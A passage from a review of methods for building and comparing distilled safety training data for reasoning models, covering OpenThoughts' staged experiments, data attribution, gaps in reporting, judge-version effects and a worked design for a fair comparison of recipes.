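Sengupta also repeated the runs. With one run per combination, the initial analysis could distinguish the effects of only three of the five changes from noise. The second set of runs showed that the noise was about a sixth of the initial estimate, which made the effect of a fourth change and several small interactions detectable.

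### The staged experiments of OpenThoughts

OpenThoughts, a project that builds open training data for reasoning models, has tested far more pipeline choices than any of the safety studies. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, report more than 1,000 controlled experiments on math, code and science data. For each option, they made a dataset of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the 7B Qwen2.5 chat model on it and averaged the scores on eight reasoning benchmarks. They worked through the pipeline in stages, usually fixing the best option before moving on:

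| Stage | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | 27 for code, 21 for math, 14 for science | The best code source beat the worst by 17.2 points |
| Mixing sources | The best 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 | One or two sources worked best |
| Choosing questions | Difficulty, length of a model's answer, text classifiers and others | Difficulty worked best for code, answer length for math and science |
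| Repeated questions and answers per question | A grid of 3 × 3 | Mostly small differences |
| Filtering answers | Correctness checks, length and others | No clear gain over using all answers |
| Teacher | R1, QwQ-32B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus | QwQ-32B worked best |

The answer-filtering experiment has a control that the safety studies lack, a random set of the same size as the filtered one. The researchers generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter and sampled 31,600 of those that passed, then compared them with a random 31,600. For math, training on the random set gave a score of 41.6, and training on the set checked by a GPT model gave 40.0. Matching the sizes isolates the filter's effect much better than comparing a filtered set with a larger unfiltered one.

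The teacher comparison agrees with the safety evidence that a stronger model is not always a better teacher. R1 scored slightly higher than QwQ-32B across twelve benchmarks (65.3 against 64.2), but students trained on QwQ-32B's answers did better than those trained on R1's, by 1.9 points with code data and 2.6 with math data.

At one stage, the researchers tested three ways of handling repeated questions, each with one, four or sixteen answers per question. For science data, going from one answer to sixteen raised the average score by 0.2 points when they kept all duplicates, 1.2 when they removed exact copies and 1.9 when they also removed near-copies. The 0.2-point gain could easily be chance, but the 1.9-point gain is nearly four times its standard error. This pattern makes sense because a dataset with duplicates already contains several answers to some questions, so extra answers add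 less.

Testing every combination of choices across the stages would have been far too expensive. For math alone, there were 21 sources, 9 combinations of duplicates and answers, and 3 teachers. Testing one stage at a time takes 33 datasets, while a full grid takes 567. R1's answers cost roughly $300 per dataset, so the total is about $10,000 for the staged approach and $170,000 for the full grid, before any training.

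This staged method saves work, but it can miss the best recipe if researchers make the choices in the wrong order, as the R1 and Gemini grid shows. Researchers who start with R1 and the default prompt and choose the teacher first would pick Gemini (30.0% against 38.0% for R1), then add the improved instruction and finish at 14.7%. If they chose the prompt first, they would keep R1 and finish at 6.7%.

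Guha and colleagues chose the teacher last, so they had tested every earlier option on R1's answers. Their conclusion about answer filters may not hold for QwQ-32B, which could make different mistakes. Retesting the closest alternatives from the earlier stages with the new teacher would help guard against this and take little extra work.

Two of their additional experiments showed strong interactions. On data from an earlier OpenThoughts release, checking answers for correctness lowered the average score of a 7B student from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised that of a 32B student from 62.1 to 64.5. In the other experiment, students trained on two different code datasets scored 47.3 and 36.7 on the GPQA-Diamond science questions. When the researchers mixed each dataset with the same science data, both students scored 52.7.

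The second result matters when developers mix safety data with other training data. A safety dataset that works best when a student trains on it alone might have no advantage in the final mixture.

### Whether these findings apply to safety

Guha and colleagues chose every option by its reasoning scores and used no safety data. They later tested the finished models for safety, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table adds their scores on the AIME 2024 math problems. All figures are in percent:

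| 7B model | AIME 2024 | Harmful responses on HarmBench | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 chat model | 15.0 | 14.5 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 51.3 | 30.5 | 2.4 |
| OpenThinker | 29.3 | 36.8 | 4.4 |
| OpenThinker2 | 60.7 | 42.8 | 2.4 |
| OpenThinker3 | 69.0 | 55.5 | 5.6 |

Each generation of OpenThinker was better at math and gave more harmful responses than the one before. Guha and colleagues describe this as a clear trade-off between reasoning and safety. DeepSeek's model is an exception. It was better at math and safer than the first OpenThinker, but it also has a different base model.

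The figures do not show which pipeline choice reduced safety the most. Between generations, the datasets grew from 114,000 to 1.2 million examples, the sources changed, and QwQ-32B replaced R1 as the teacher. If the researchers kept the models from their 1,000 experiments, they could run HarmBench on them and find out without further training.

The result is still a reason not to copy the OpenThoughts recipe for safety data, because its options were chosen for their performance on other tasks. In one test, removing self-correcting phrases such as "wait" from the reasoning traces shortened them from about 11,600 tokens to 328 and lowered the average score on four benchmarks from 51.4 to 26.3. In tests by Zhang, Loye and colleagues, however, short safety traces worked about as well as long ones.

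The finding on answer filters probably doesn't carry over unchanged to safety data either. A wrong math answer may still contain useful reasoning, but an answer that helps with a harmful request teaches the student to comply. The practical result could still be similar if the teacher is firmly instructed.

The OpenThoughts procedure is easier to transfer. Safety researchers could use the same dataset size, student model and tests at every stage, and include a random control for every filter. They would need to choose the option at each stage that does best on safety, over-refusal and reasoning together.

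### Scoring single training examples

All these designs compare whole datasets. Data attribution methods instead estimate how much each training example contributes to a behavior. The best-known approach, the influence function, estimates what would happen if one example $z$ had slightly more weight in training. In the form that Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) use in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, it is

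$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}H_\theta^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

Here $f$ measures the behavior, for example the average log-probability of refusing a set of harmful requests. $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ is the loss on the example, $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and $H_\theta$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive score predicts that more weight on the example would make refusals more likely.

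In practice, the predictions are a poor guide to which examples to remove. Luo and colleagues calculated scores for the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They mainly targeted the models' tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. Deleting the selected examples, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting the answers in those examples had a strong effect in the intended direction, larger than the effect of rewriting answers in randomly chosen examples. They report a similar contrast for safety refusals.

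If this holds for distilled safety data, the scores may be more useful for choosing which answers the teacher should rewrite than for filtering more strictly. That is consistent with the finding that a better instruction to R1 helped more than an ordinary safety filter, though the instruction changed all the answers, not just the influential ones.

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) applied a related method to safety fine-tuning. Their dataset had 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 helpful answers to harmless ones. For each example, they took a single training step on Llama-3.2-3B and measured how it changed the relationship between the model's internal features and its tendency to refuse. Training on a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened refusals of violent scenes, as expected, but also shifted the model toward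 compliance on questions about copyright permission.

They flagged examples whose main effect was on an unrelated topic, then retrained the model without them. The table shows refusals on 100 harmful and 100 harmless test prompts:

| Training data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 |
| Without automatically flagged examples | 96 | 36 |
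| Without flagged examples that a person also judged unsuitable | 96 | 28 |

The automatic flags barely helped. With human review of the flagged examples, the model refused ten fewer harmless prompts but also one fewer harmful prompt, which raised overall accuracy by 4.5 points in a single training run. However, removing examples also changed the balance between refusals and helpful answers, which can reduce over-refusal by itself. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they need a control with randomly removed examples. Their simplified model of refusal was also weak. It classified 69.6% of test prompts correctly, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common class.

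Attribution can take a lot of compute for large models, as *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) points out. The choice of method can also affect the result. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete view, and that people could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

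Even accurate scores would not replace a grid. R1 wrote every answer in STAR-1, so comparing its examples can't show what another teacher would have contributed. Researchers could mix answers from two teachers and compare each teacher's average score, but a student trained on the mixture could behave differently from one trained on either teacher alone.

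## Fair comparison when details are missing

To change one part of a recipe, researchers must first reproduce the rest, and published papers often omit details they need. The table covers the four recipes compared earlier, plus ThinkSafe. Its entries come only from the papers, so they may miss settings in the code that some groups released. Names in quotation marks appear in the papers without a version or date.

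| Detail | SafeChain | STAR-1 | RealSafe-R1 | Improved CoT | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher version | DeepSeek's 70B distilled model | "DeepSeek-R1" | "DeepSeek-R1" | "DeepSeek-R1" | The student itself |
| Sampling settings for the answers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not in main text | Stated |
| Generation prompt | None described | Printed | Printed | Printed | Printed |
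| Filter version | "Llama-Guard" | "GPT-4o" | No filter model named | "ReasoningShield" | Llama-Guard-3-8B |
| Share of answers rejected | Only counts of surviving requests | Stated | Not stated | Not in main text | Stated for each model |
| Check for overlap with tests | None described | Described, with thresholds | None described | For XSTest only | None described |
| Training steps | Uncertain | 40 | About 117, by calculation | Unknown, as epochs are not stated | Can be calculated |
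| Seeds or repeated training | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not in main text | Not stated |
| Released | Data, weights | Data, weights | Weights | Code, data | Code, data, weights |

Lee and colleagues describe data generation most fully. Each ThinkSafe student wrote one answer per request at a temperature of 0.6, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Wang and colleagues give the fullest account of training, including the two warm-up steps.

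The name DeepSeek-R1 can be ambiguous, because DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025. The STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 papers appeared in April 2025, so their teacher must be the original. Zhang, Loye and colleagues filtered their answers with ReasoningShield, which appeared in May 2025, so those answers could come from either version.

The missing temperature matters most for SafeChain's five-of-five rule. At a temperature of 0, all five answers would be the same, so the rule would be no stricter than checking one. At a high temperature, it would remove many more requests. SafeChain lists a temperature of 0.6 for the same 70B model in its safety tests. The dataset was probably generated at that temperature too, but the paper doesn't say so.

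STAR-1 has the only full check for overlap with the tests. Wang and colleagues removed training requests that shared an eight-word sequence with a test question, scored above 0.6 on a measure of shared vocabulary, or scored above 0.7 on a measure of similar meaning. Another group could apply the same check to any dataset. Rebuilding STAR-1's pool of requests would be harder, because the sequence length for finding near-copies within the pool varied from five to eight words with the size and quality of each source, and the description of this step doesn't list the length for each one.

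### Two versions of the same judge

A missing version number can look like a technicality, but it can change which method seems to work. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, scored several defenses with both Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4. One defense was SafeChain. Another was SafeInfer, which requires no fine-tuning of the deployed model and instead adjusts its internal activations and token probabilities as it writes. The table shows the share of responses that each judge labeled safe on JailbreakBench, the source of JBB-Behaviors, in percent:

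| | 7B, Llama Guard 3 | 7B, Llama Guard 4 | 8B, Llama Guard 3 | 8B, Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's original | 53 | 73 | 67 | 75 |
| With SafeChain | 74 | 83 | 83 | 88 |
| With SafeInfer | 66 | 73 | 78 | 65 |

SafeChain improves the 7B model by 21 points under one version of Llama Guard and by 10 under the other. SafeInfer improves the 8B model by 11 points under Llama Guard 3 but worsens it by 10 points under Llama Guard 4. The study does not check either judge against human labels on these responses, so it doesn't show which version is more accurate. If a paper names only "Llama-Guard", readers can't tell which version's results to compare with its numbers.

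### Errors in later descriptions

Even details that a paper reports can change when other researchers repeat them. Jiang and colleagues name the 70B distilled model as SafeChain's teacher. Lee and colleagues describe the teacher as "DeepSeek-R1 (685B)", which is a different and much safer model. Anyone relying on that description would conclude that SafeChain and STAR-1 had the same teacher, and wrongly rule out the teacher as a reason for SafeChain's weaker results. Lee and colleagues cite the later conference version of the SafeChain paper, so a revision might explain the discrepancy.

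Kim and colleagues give SafeChain's size as 4,000 examples instead of 40,000. This error makes SafeChain look four times the size of STAR-1 instead of forty times, which greatly weakens the claim that "less is more". They also say SafeChain was "meticulously curated" to include reasoning that shows how to identify risks, but no step in the original pipeline selected for such reasoning.

Findings can change in the same way when later papers cite them. Zhang, Loye and colleagues cite the SafeChain paper as evidence that safety tuning tends to impair math and programming. In that paper, Jiang and colleagues did find this for tuning on GPT-3.5's answers, but their main claim is that tuning on SafeChain preserves these skills.

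Some errors begin in the original paper. SafeChain states in its conclusion that its dataset did well on DeepSeek's 1.5B and 7B models, but its experiments used the 7B and 8B models. A comparison should take its details from the methods section or, better, from the released files. Counting a dataset's rows takes a minute and would catch a tenfold error in its reported size.

### Why details go missing

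Researchers rarely explain why they omit details, so readers mostly have to guess. Companies have a commercial reason to keep data and policies private. Wang and colleagues wrote their own eight policies because earlier work on deliberative alignment didn't provide concrete ones. An outside group can imitate the method but can't reproduce OpenAI's version.

Experiments can also be hard to repeat when a model is available only through a company's servers. Jiang and colleagues tested Google's Gemini-Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi-k1.5 while both were experimental, and warned that the companies might stop showing the reasoning traces. They also found no public reference for Kimi's recommended sampling settings. Anthropic has since withdrawn Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the teachers in Zhang, Loye and colleagues' experiments, so even with a complete description, other researchers can no longer generate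 new answers with it and can only use the saved ones.

Providers' terms may discourage disclosure too. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models, while DeepSeek released R1 under a license that permits distillation. A cautious university lawyer might prefer not to publish thousands of GPT-4o's answers, even though a small safety-trained student is unlikely to compete with it commercially. Zhang, Loye and colleagues still name GPT-4o and Claude as teachers and say that they released their data.

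Fear of misuse can justify withholding rejected answers, which may contain working instructions for crimes, and successful jailbreak prompts, which would help attackers. But it is a poor reason to withhold a temperature, a classifier version or the number of rejected answers, since none of these would help anyone attack a model. Page limits are an even weaker reason, because these details would fit in a short appendix or a text file in the repository.

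### What each level of disclosure allows

If the developers released their data, other researchers can train the same students on every dataset and run the same tests. This removes differences in students, training and scoring, although it still compares whole datasets rather than individual pipeline choices. SafeChain, STAR-1, Improved CoT and ThinkSafe can all be compared this way. In ThinkSafe, however, each student generates its own data, so training a different student on that data tests the data but not the method.

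RealSafe-R1 is the main example of a recipe published without its data. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues print their prompt and name their sources of requests, but they don't say how they detected explicit refusals or how many answers they discarded. Other researchers have to guess these details, so the dataset they regenerate is a new one based on the recipe. For example, the 7B student that Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained with the RealSafe prompt was much less safe than the released RealSafe-R1 model.

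One regenerated dataset would therefore be a poor substitute for the original. Regenerating the data with several open teachers and reporting the range is better. For the improved instruction, the attack success rate ranged from 6.7% with R1 to 14.7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If another recipe scored 10%, the ranking of the two recipes would depend on the teacher.

With only the weights, researchers can retest the model but can't learn what made it safe. Retesting is still worthwhile, because two groups got opposite results for SafeChain's effect on math. Jiang and colleagues report that SafeChain raised the 8B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 43.3%. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested the SafeChain group's 8B model under their own settings and found a drop from 50.6% to 40.5%.

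The difference probably comes from the original model's score. Jiang and colleagues used greedy decoding, and the model solved only 5 of the 30 problems. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues sampled several answers at a temperature of 0.6. Greedy decoding can make a reasoning model get stuck repeating itself, and Jiang's group penalized repetition only in the coding tests. SafeChain may therefore have made the model less repetitive without making it better at math. Whatever the cause, testing both models under the same settings reversed the conclusion.

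When a developer releases neither data nor weights, its claims are about the whole system. Jiang and colleagues found that Gemini-Thinking responded safely to 89.5% of StrongREJECT requests and Kimi-k1.5 to 76.4%, but they warn that external safety filters may have raised these figures. An outside tester sees only what the service returns and can't be certain that the model wrote the refusals. OpenAI's results for o1 call for the same caution. They are evidence that its combination of data, policies, SFT and RL worked in its own tests, but they don't estimate the effect of the distilled examples separately.

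### A comparison worked through

Suppose a developer wants to choose among SafeChain, STAR-1, Improved CoT and RealSafe for DeepSeek's 7B and 8B models. Data exists for the first three. For STAR-1, the developer uses the variant with 915 harmless examples, since the original contains none. The developer has to regenerate RealSafe and could create one version each with R1, QwQ-32B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, for a total of six datasets to compare.

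The developer first removes any test question that resembles a training request in any of the six datasets. This is fairer than removing the overlapping training requests, which would change the datasets being compared. XSTest is unsuitable for measuring over-refusal because Improved CoT trained on part of it, so the harmless test prompts should come from a collection that none of the recipes used.

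The remaining questions are split into two sets, one for choosing training settings and one for the final scores. The same six settings are then tried on each dataset, combining learning rates of 0.000005, 0.00001 and 0.00002 with either 40 or 120 training steps at a batch size of 128. They include the learning rates that all four groups used or recommended. STAR-1 used 40 steps, and 120 is close to RealSafe-R1's 117.

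Developers should fix the rule for choosing a setting in advance. A developer who picks the lowest attack success rate will tend to pick the student that refuses the most. One reasonable rule is to pick the lowest attack success rate among students that refuse at most 10% of harmless prompts and lose at most 2 points of reasoning accuracy. Some datasets may produce no student that meets both limits. This is most likely with RealSafe, which has no harmless examples, and the developer should report it as a finding.

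After choosing a setting for each dataset and student, the developer trains three new students with different random seeds and scores them on the unused questions. Reusing the best student from the search would exaggerate its quality, because the best of six scores is partly luck.

The number of runs is

$$R = D \times S \times (T + K)$$

where $D$ is the number of datasets, $S$ the number of student models, $T$ the number of settings in the search and $K$ the number of final runs. SafeChain also needs two extra runs at its published length of two epochs, which is far more training than the search allows.

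| Stage | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Search for settings | 6 datasets × 2 students × 6 settings | 72 |
| Final training | 6 datasets × 2 students × 3 seeds | 36 |
| SafeChain at its published length | 1 dataset × 2 students | 2 |
| Total | | 110 |

STAR-1's training took 45 minutes for 40 steps on eight GPUs. At that speed, a run of 120 steps would take 2 hours and 15 minutes, and a run of SafeChain's published length would take about 12 hours. The whole comparison would take roughly seven to nine days on the same machine, depending on which settings perform best. SafeChain's long answers to harmless requests, generating the RealSafe data, and testing the students would all add to that time.

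Three final runs are enough to detect large differences but not small ones. If the scores vary between runs as much as Gemma's did in the o1-mini study, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about

$$1.1\times\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}}\approx 0.9$$

Training variation alone could therefore hide a difference of less than about two points, and the limited number of test questions adds uncertainty. The developer should also save every response and score it with at least two judges, then have people label a sample of the responses the judges disagree on.

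This comparison would show which of the six datasets works best for these two students. To learn why it works best, the developer would have to vary one of its parts, as in the grids described earlier. Starting from the best dataset would keep that second experiment small.

### Does a common setting favor some recipes?

Training every student in the same way may be unfair. A learning rate that suits 1,000 short refusals may be too low or too high for 40,000 long reasoning traces, so the choice of setting could determine which dataset performs best. The two groups' conflicting results for STAR-1 show how much results for the same dataset can differ.

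Zhang, Loye and colleagues' tests partly support the objection. In the later version of their study, they tried learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001 on the 7B student. The lowest rate slightly improved reasoning but let many more attacks succeed, and the high rates hurt both safety and reasoning. A badly chosen common rate could therefore make any recipe look poor. But 0.000005 worked best for all three types of reasoning they compared, so using that rate for all of them would have been fair. The three datasets were the same size and had similar requests. SafeChain and STAR-1 differ far more, so there is less reason to expect one setting to suit both.

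Using each recipe's published settings doesn't solve the problem. Those settings suited the original student and hardware, and some groups searched harder than others for good ones. Zhang, Loye and colleagues tuned the learning rate for their own data, apparently on the same tests used for the final results. The released STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 models got no such tuning. That advantage could explain part of a small difference, but probably not the large gap between Improved CoT and STAR-1 on PAIR attacks.

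A better reply to the objection is to give every recipe the same number of attempts at finding a good setting. The worked comparison does this. It runs every dataset at all six settings, so it also provides the common-setting comparison without extra runs. If the same dataset wins at every setting, the objection has little force. If the winner changes, the developer should report both the best and typical scores. A recipe that works at five of the six settings may be more useful than one that scores slightly better at a single setting, since most developers who adopt it will have a different student and little time for tuning.

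Equal tuning can still be unfair if the range of settings is too narrow, so SafeChain gets the two extra runs. LoRA should have its own search for the same reason.

### Reporting standards

General standards already cover many of the missing details. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) is the closest match. It includes questions about how the creators collected and cleaned the data and whether they saved the raw data, which for a distilled dataset includes the rejected answers. But it predates the widespread use of model-written training data, so it has no specific questions about the teacher's version, temperature or generation prompt.

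*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2019) proposes a card that describes a finished model's intended uses, test results and, more briefly, training data. A good card for RealSafe-R1 would help someone decide whether to use the model, but it might not let them regenerate the 15,000 training examples.

The NeurIPS machine learning conference requires each paper to include a checklist covering the experiment's training settings, how the researchers chose them, error bars and the computing resources used. The checklist questions address the missing steps and seeds in the audit. Researchers may answer "no" if they explain why, so a completed checklist doesn't guarantee that they reported these details.

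The Foundation Model Transparency Index, launched in 2023 by a group led by Stanford researchers, scores large AI developers on 100 indicators covering areas such as data, computing power and usage policies. It can put pressure on a company like OpenAI, but it doesn't score individual academic datasets. A developer could also get a high total while omitting the detail that matters for a particular comparison. For example, it might describe its energy use and complaint procedures thoroughly but not name the teacher that wrote its safety data.

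None of these standards would produce the full audit table, so a distilled safety dataset also needs a short supplement covering the teacher, the filter and the overlap with common tests. The supplement is best kept as a file inside the dataset, with the number of examples and exact model names in machine-readable form. Other researchers could then copy SafeChain's teacher and size into their tables instead of retyping them from memory or another paper's summary.
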